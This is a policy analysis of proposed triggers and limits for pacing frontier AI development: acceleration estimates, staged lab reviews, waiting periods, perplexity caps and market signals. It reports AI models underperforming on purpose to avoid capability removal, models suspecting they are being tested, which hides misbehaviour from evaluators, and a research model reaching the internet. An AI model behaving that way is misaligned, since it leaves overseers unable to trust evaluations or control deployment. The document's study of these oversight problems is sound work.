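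In other cases the trigger could fire too late. If the company can check the results, a 50 percent success rate is more useful than it sounds, because four independent attempts would give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. The trigger could also be late because METR's regular updates cover public models, while the danger at this stage comes from private ones. An outside body would need access before internal use begins and would have to publish or act quickly. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and published them on November 9, 47 days later. It judged the model a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

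### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which gave METR staff eleven weeks of unusual access to its data and employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

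The estimate depends on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

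A figure close to two matters because two is Anthropic's own threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". One leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

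Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic was more cautious in its filing for a stock market listing, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the disagreement is about whether overall progress has to double or AI alone has to double it. As Cotra describes the rule, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy than a doubling due to AI alone. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Both figures are far below OpenAI's fivefold indicator.

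Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, but its models improve only about twice as fast, probably because research also involves work like choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 56 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

AI may also take over more of that work. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

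In data from inside OpenAI, the length of the tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark projections implied, according to Naam. Research at OpenAI may still be speeding up, since growth slower than a very steep projection can still be fast.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. These newer safeguards don't depend on measuring acceleration. They followed an incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

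OpenAI now runs its models in an isolated environment during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that models train without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The next stage, use by staff, involves alignment tests and close monitoring.

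These reviews would catch a dangerous model that a release rule would miss, provided the tests revealed the danger. They don't require evidence that research has sped up, and OpenAI can carry them out before most of its employees rely on the model. The 35-second stop is less useful if nobody notices a problem for two days.

The line between research and staff use is also harder to draw than OpenAI's stages suggest. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may move gradually from experiments to everyday work, with no single moment of deployment. If ten researchers test a new model by asking it to improve the training code, and they keep the improvements, the model has helped build its successor while still in the research stage.

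The reviews also don't limit speed, since a model that behaves well and passes every test can start work on the next model the same day. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI also began in November to let outside groups assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. That should make careless approvals less likely, but it won't slow a model that meets the standard.

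### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the recommended wait as 60 to 90 days. The law would also require a risk assessment whenever a developer started training a frontier model or using one internally, which would avoid California's problem with the word "extensive".

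As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days before staff can use a new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work during that time.

The effect depends on how long each generation takes. This table makes the generous assumption that all work on the next model stops during the wait:

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
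|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 196 days (8% longer) | 242 days (33% longer) | 272 days (49% longer) |
| 91 days | 105 days (15% longer) | 151 days (66% longer) | 181 days (99% longer) |
| 28 days | 42 days (50% longer) | 88 days (214% longer) | 118 days (321% longer) |

A 60-day wait would limit a company to six generations a year, however good its models became at research. The wait has little effect at an ordinary pace but a large one if AI shortens a generation to four weeks. It therefore slows development most in the situation it's meant for, and nobody has to measure an acceleration first.

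In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If that model already made them twice as fast, they would go on working at that pace during the wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. The wait Amodei recommends writing into law would add 360 to 540 days, which is enough for some serious safety research, though not the full stop that Häggström wants.

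Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition also helps explain the gap between 14 days and 60 days. Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. A law would make its American competitors wait too, but not developers in China.

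The rule could also miss a rapid series of small improvements. It applies only to a significantly more capable model, so a developer might train ten versions, each slightly better than the one before, and claim that none qualified. Drafters could prevent this by requiring each version to be compared with the last model that completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

The exemption for safety work is harder to fix. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better research assistant. If a company uses the new model to develop such a method during the wait, then uses the method to train the next model, the new model has helped build its successor after all. Banning all safety work with the new model would close that gap, but it would also prevent safety researchers from using the company's best model.

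## Which triggers can be checked and which can be manipulated

A developer that decides whether its own new model is "significantly" more capable can avoid Amodei's waiting period without openly breaking the rule. Most triggers have a weakness like this. Four questions help to find it: who produces the number the trigger depends on, whether an outsider can reproduce it, who gains by changing it, and how much they can change it.

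| Indicator | Who produces it? | Can an outsider reproduce it? | Who gains by moving it? | How far can they move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's profits | The firm, with an auditor | Partly, from published accounts | The firm, by lowering them | By billions, through timing and corporate structure |
| National unemployment and growth | A statistical agency | The calculation, but not the survey | Governments, and firms that would owe more | One firm, hardly at all; a government, somewhat |
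| Benefit claims | State agencies | No | Employers, by discouraging claims | Moderately |
| Layoffs due to AI | The employer | No | The employer, in either direction | Almost completely |
| Training computation | The developer | Only roughly | The developer, by lowering it | Little by miscounting, a lot by better methods |
| Ability tests | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Only with access to the model | The developer, by lowering the score | A lot |
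| Perplexity | The developer | Only with access to the pretrained model | The developer, by raising it | A lot, at almost no cost |

### Profits

A firm that has signed a windfall clause gains by reporting lower profits, and it could do so by moving some of them to an affiliate. Suppose the clause covers only a parent company, which makes a profit of $1.5 trillion. If the parent pays a subsidiary $400 billion for the use of its software, the parent's profit falls to $1.1 trillion and its payment under the 2020 schedule falls from $74 billion to about $10 billion.

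Drafters can prevent this by using consolidated accounts, which leave out payments within a group and include profits from every country. A trigger based on profits in one country would be much easier to avoid, because companies could shift profits elsewhere. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

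Consolidated accounts don't help if the company splits in two. A firm with $2.37 trillion in profits would owe $247 billion, but two independent firms with half that profit each would together owe about $21 billion. A contract would have to bind any company that a signatory spins off.

Firms can also move profits between years. If a company buys $100 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years, it deducts $16.7 billion a year. If it assumes three years, it deducts $33.3 billion, so its profits are lower at first and higher later. Both assumptions can be honest. At the start of 2025, Meta raised the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five.

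Auditors limit how much profit a firm can hide. Executives also usually want to show investors high profits, and hiding profits from a clause based on the published accounts would mean hiding them from investors too. The low starting rate also gives firms less reason to hide profits. At its current pace, Nvidia would have to hide $143 billion of profit to avoid paying $1.4 billion.

### Unemployment and growth

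One firm can barely move the national unemployment rate. In a labor force of 170 million, 0.1 percentage points is 170,000 people. To raise the rate that much, Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, would have to dismiss about one in nine of its American workers, and all of them would have to stay unemployed and keep looking for work. An AI developer that wanted a lower rate to reduce its tax under H.R. 10044 could not hire enough people to make a visible difference, especially since the monthly figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 points.

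Outsiders can recalculate the rate because the government publishes the survey's anonymous responses. They can't repeat the interviews, and fewer households now agree to take part.

A government has more influence over its own statistics than any firm does. On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, and said without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. Commissioners don't calculate the figures, and nobody has shown that the firing changed any. But political pressure on the agency would probably be greater if a change of a tenth of a point in one of its statistics could start a large program.

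Figures can also be missing. During the government shutdown that fall, the Bureau didn't conduct its October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025. A rule that required six consecutive months above 5.5 percent would need a provision for missing months. The Senate's unemployment bill partly deals with this by averaging the latest three months for which every state has figures.

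Argentina shows more clearly how a change in statistical method can affect whether a growth trigger is met. It had issued securities that paid investors if its economy grew fast enough, which for 2013 meant about 3.2 percent. In 2014 the government changed the base year for its GDP figures. Growth for 2013, which early estimates had put at 4.9 percent, came out at about 3 percent, and Argentina paid nothing. A London court ruled in 2023 that Argentina owed investors about €1.3 billion. Changing the base year is normal statistical practice, so a contract should specify which version of the figures counts.

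National unemployment is easy to dispute as evidence about AI. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) concludes that federal data can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. If unemployment rises by a percentage point, AI companies can blame interest rates or tariffs while their critics blame AI. At a Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, the economist Liya Palagashvili said that weak employment among young people in fields exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. Some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out.

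Comparing occupations would help, but the survey is small. If it reaches 50,000 workers and one in 200 is a programmer, it includes 250 programmers. If five of them lost their jobs, the unemployment rate for programmers would rise by two points. Employers' wage records cover far more people, but Beech notes that the federal version arrives four to six months late and doesn't list occupations.

### Benefit claims and layoff reports

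Data on benefit claims are available every week, which makes them attractive as a trigger. But employers have a reason to keep claims low, because a company's unemployment insurance tax usually rises when its former workers claim benefits. Beech reports that some employers actively deter workers from applying. If many did so in a downturn, a trigger based on claims would fire later, and the workers who were deterred would also go without benefits.

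A trigger based on layoffs caused by AI would be the easiest to manipulate, because the employer who decides on the layoffs also reports the reason for them. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers whether automation contributed to the mass layoffs they report. In the first months, no employer said yes. Automation may have played no part in those layoffs, or employers may not have wanted to admit that it did.

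Under two bipartisan US Senate bills, the government would collect more information about AI's effects on jobs. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report these effects on their own jobs to the Labor Department every quarter. The department would publish the results, adding a regular national count. The other bill, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff and would add questions about AI to federal surveys.

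The count of AI-related layoffs would depend heavily on definitions. Suppose a company dismisses 1,000 people, 900 because it has dropped a product and 100 because AI now does their work. All 1,000 might count if employers must report every mass layoff in which AI was a factor, but none would if AI must be the main reason for the layoff as a whole. Carol Rogers, who directs an Indiana research center, told the senators that they needed standard definitions.

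Existing mass-layoff notices are a weak basis for such a count. Beech points out that employers send them to state and local governments but not the federal government, and that the notices leave out smaller employers, remote workers and independent contractors.

Officials could still use the new reports to compare what a company told the Labor Department with what it told investors, and researchers could check whether companies that reported AI layoffs had adopted AI. Companies would probably answer most honestly while no tax or payment depended on their answers, so the reports are better as evidence for legislators than as a trigger.

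### Training computation

The amount of computing a developer uses in training is fairly hard to fake because it requires a large number of chips for a long time:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

At 40 percent of capacity, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would take about 60 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. An inspector could check that fairly well with the purchase records and electricity bills.

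People without such access have done worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that this is far less than outsiders had assumed. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. If the figure includes fine-tuning, they would fall below California's threshold even if the operations were counted correctly.

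### Tests of ability

A test score shows the least a model can do, because the result depends on how many attempts, how much time and which tools the testers allow. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it would solve about 89 percent of the tasks within ten attempts. A company could therefore report a true score that stays below a threshold by limiting the number of attempts.

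Good testers can also run out of difficult tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not determine the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

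AI companies normally want high test scores because high scores help them sell models. If a threshold used a test that a company advertises, the company would lose customers by lowering its score. Companies don't advertise a model's ability to make viruses, so tests of dangerous abilities lack this protection against manipulation.

A model can also lower its own score. In 2024, Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and a document saying that if they scored above 50 percent, the developer would remove their mathematical knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34 percent right, compared with 99 percent when the document gave it a reason to do well. The setup was artificial, but the 50 percent cutoff worked like a capability threshold.

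Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, rather than what it can do.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test:

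observed rate = 5% × (1 − 96%) = 0.2%

In 1,000 trials, testers would see about two incidents instead of 50. This is close to the worst case, because the Institute's figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it changed its behavior. A model might also behave well for other reasons. But a low rate of misbehavior is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test so often.

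Monitoring models in real use avoids some of this problem, but it finds faults only after the model has begun work. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the same institute, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as separate parts of oversight.

Vague definitions leave companies room for interpretation even when the measurement is good. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but called a doubling plausible in the private version of the same report. METR suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have been more informative. Whether the pace had doubled or only come close would matter little in most contexts, but it determined whether Anthropic had to say that it had crossed its own threshold.

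The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A revision may well improve the threshold, but outsiders then have to check the new threshold as well as the result measured against it.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

The same risk report argued that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

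METR staff reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

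Their reason for agreeing weakens as models improve. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new safety argument.

The review shows that an outsider can catch a misleading public account, though in this case it required access to the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

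METR could not check whether the internal report was complete, because it used no other evidence. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its misuse filters. A reviewer who saw only the company's documents during those months would have missed the gap too.

Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it.

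Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis, but it can still remove confidential information, as it did from METR's November assessment. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for a company that wants to slow the race, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

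Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In November, METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, which suggests that those ties don't prevent criticism. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes and METR can't order a halt, is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who, unlike METR, have legal authority.

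### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI worth billions of dollars depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both companies had strong reasons to write a clear trigger, but they changed it repeatedly.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2023, OpenAI's public description of its structure said that its board would determine when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's license and other commercial terms would apply only to pre-AGI technology. OpenAI would therefore both build the system and decide when Microsoft lost access to new technology.

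The Information reported in December 2024 that a private 2023 agreement included a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would meet the test when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any declaration that OpenAI had met the test.

| Terms | Test | Who decides | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
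| Public description, 2023 | Outperforming people at most valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's license does not cover the new system |
| Private agreement of 2023, as reported | Capability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval | Microsoft loses access to newer technology |
| October 2025 | AGI, in a declaration by OpenAI | An independent expert panel | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, and Microsoft loses its rights to research methods |
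| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Revenue sharing runs through 2030, up to a cap |

The reported test concerned the capability to earn profits rather than profits already earned, which makes it less objective than a profit figure might seem beside a definition of intelligence. OpenAI could in principle have declared the test met while it was still losing money, based on a forecast that would have been hard for Microsoft to check. An ordinary product could also earn $100 billion without being able to do most human work.

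Requiring Microsoft's approval gave the test some protection against manipulation, since Microsoft would lose whatever OpenAI gained. The risk was a deadlock if OpenAI declared AGI and Microsoft refused to agree.

The expert panel announced in October 2025 addressed the conflict of interest, but the announcement didn't say who would serve on it or what evidence would be enough. The companies also reduced what was at stake by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. Its rights to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest.

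The latest terms, from April 2026, removed the trigger from revenue sharing. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, because the same deal let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers. Still, two companies with good lawyers and inside knowledge of the technology chose a date over a test for AGI, and a government would have less information than either of them.

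### A limit based on perplexity

Perplexity is a much more precise measure than AGI. It shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call the loss. They measure the loss after pretraining, when the model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when the model learns from rewards.

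On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI based on perplexity and other measures. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these advances could come faster than improvements in monitoring.

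Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

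The measure can detect a change in pace quickly. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the measure useful but notes that OpenAI used little test data.

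Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies might also respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions, and that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents at Anthropic.

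Kaplan also objects that a developer can make the loss worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability.

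A milder version would be enough to defeat a limit. Suppose two tokens in every 1,000 contain a Z, and a developer trains the model to give each of them a probability of 10^-20. Each of those tokens then adds about 46 to the total loss, which raises the average loss per token by about 0.09. That increase would hide seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

An auditor would notice such a crude trick, because almost all the extra loss would come from a few tokens. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to see whether hidden ability comes back. Some changes would be harder to judge. Training models to predict several tokens at once, for example, could be a real improvement, an evasion or both.

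Even innocent differences in how companies measure loss make a common limit difficult to set. If one model divides a passage into 20 tokens and another divides it into 25, the first has a 25 percent higher loss per token even if they predict the passage equally well. Measuring the loss per character would fix that. Each company also uses its own test data, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set. The third party would have to keep the texts secret, or developers could train on them.

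Companies could also make perplexity look worse without losing sales, because customers never use the pretrained model. Advertised scores are protected from this because lowering them could drive buyers away. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, which companies would have reason not to lower, along with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. But a model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the monitoring results, and estimates of the research speed-up vary widely with the method.

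Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since the industry could improve the rule as people found ways around it. They doubt it would be enough alone, because reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models might already be able to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

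## Market prices and prediction markets as triggers

AI developers produce most of the numbers behind capability thresholds, and they often gain by changing them. Market prices come from traders, who lose money when they are wrong. Prices also depend on what traders expect, so they can change before an event happens. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) explain that the price in a financial market combines the different pieces of information that many speculators hold. One trader may know that a model can do a junior lawyer's work, and another that a large law firm is about to buy it. A government that watched the price could start preparing before the firm dismissed anyone.

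It could watch the valuations of AI companies, long-term interest rates, or prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

### AI company valuations

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. A trigger set at a market value of $1 trillion would already have fired, even though a windfall clause would so far have collected nothing from the company.

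The same listing shows how uncertain a valuation can be. On November 10, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of at most $1.02 trillion. The final figure was almost 50% higher, but below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

Valuations can also fall while AI becomes more capable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Loses $900 Billion in Seven Sessions as Bear Case Builds* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost more than $900 billion in market value in seven trading sessions. Its quarterly profits were still rising at the time. Moneycontrol's *Nvidia News* (2026) calls the company's weekly fall its steepest in 18 years. The economist Anna Wong blamed competition, pointing to a 50 percent drop in the price of Anthropic's tokens. In *The AI Bubble* (2026), the economist Dean Baker sees a bubble deflating and adds that Nvidia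 may face legal trouble over sales to Chinese front companies. Neither explanation requires AI to have become less capable, and the same month METR judged Anthropic's newest model a substantial step forward on checkable tasks. Cheaper tokens also make it easier for employers to replace people, so a valuation trigger could stop payments just as more workers needed them.

Hype causes the opposite error. If investors wrongly believe that a model will soon run whole companies, its developer's market value rises as much as if they were right.

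Share prices don't seem to respond much to individual models either. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading developers released major models. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved consistently around those dates. Traders may have known about some of the releases beforehand, but a trigger meant to catch capability jumps should respond to at least some major releases.

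Even well-informed investors may pay more for AI shares than their forecasts alone would justify. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. Suppose a share will pay $1,000 if AI automates most work and $100 if it doesn't, and the chance of automation is 5 percent. The average payment is $145. But if automation would leave investors poor, an extra dollar might be worth three times as much to them in that case, and they would pay about $223 for the share. An official who read that price as a plain forecast would put the chance of automation at 14 percent.

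A correct forecast of fast growth could even lower share prices, because investors would also discount future profits more heavily (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*). A share that will earn $5 next year is worth $100 if profits grow by 2 percent a year and investors discount them at 7 percent. If growth rises to 5 percent and the discount rate to 11 percent, the share is worth $83.

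### The interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues think long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better signal. Their argument has five steps:

1. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are rich than when they are poor.
2. If people expect AI to make them much richer by 2045, they have less reason to save for 2045 and more reason to borrow against it.
3. If they expect AI to kill everyone by 2045, they also have less reason to save, because nobody will be left to spend the money.
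4. When people save less and borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher interest.
5. Long-term real rates should therefore rise well before either outcome, and low rates suggest that traders expect neither.

Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, which can be extended to include the risk of extinction:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × yearly growth in consumption

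Here *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, impatience is 1 percent a year, and people expect ordinary growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. It rises to 31 percent if they expect 30 percent growth, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI. If they expect ordinary growth and a 10 percent chance of extinction each year, it rises to 13 percent.

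Those increases would be easy to see, but the estimates apply only if traders are sure. At 3 percent interest, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $41.20 today. If there is a 10 percent chance that the $100 will be worthless to its owner, because the owner will be either dead or too rich to need it, the bond is worth $37.08 and yields only about 3.4 percent. Even a 50 percent chance raises the yield only to 5.4 percent. Yields on shorter bonds are more sensitive. If the same 10 percent chance falls within ten years, the yield on a ten-year bond rises from 3 to 4.1 percent.

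Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Much of the data comes from overlapping periods, so it contains fewer independent observations than it seems to. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In the second case, a trigger based on interest rates would miss transformative AI.

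### Bond yields around model releases

If the argument is right, real rates should rise when a new model shows faster progress than traders expected. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with US government bonds, including TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation. Yields instead fell after releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks.

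Many other things move bond yields, so the study compared its results with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. The declines within 15 trading days of a release were larger than chance would easily explain, but the evidence was weaker over 30 days. The study also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and yields changed little around the other 13.

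Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, expected growth would fall by almost 1.5 points, most of the growth a rich country normally expects. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

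AI could make some people much richer while threatening the wages of the rest, and this could push interest rates in either direction. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Workers who can't invest in AI save desperately because they expect to lose their wages. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, people compete to own AI before it replaces their labor, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, according to The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. Maresca says the two papers mark the range of theoretical possibilities, but a range from nearly zero to 16 percent is too wide to be much help in choosing a threshold.

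Another explanation is that faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer and lower their yields. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author propose this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for it, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

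The fall in yields may also depend on which models researchers count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) expanded the sample to 47 models by including open-weight ones. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Traders may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

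Real rates have risen since 2020, but apparently not because of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point, but the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rest is unexplained.

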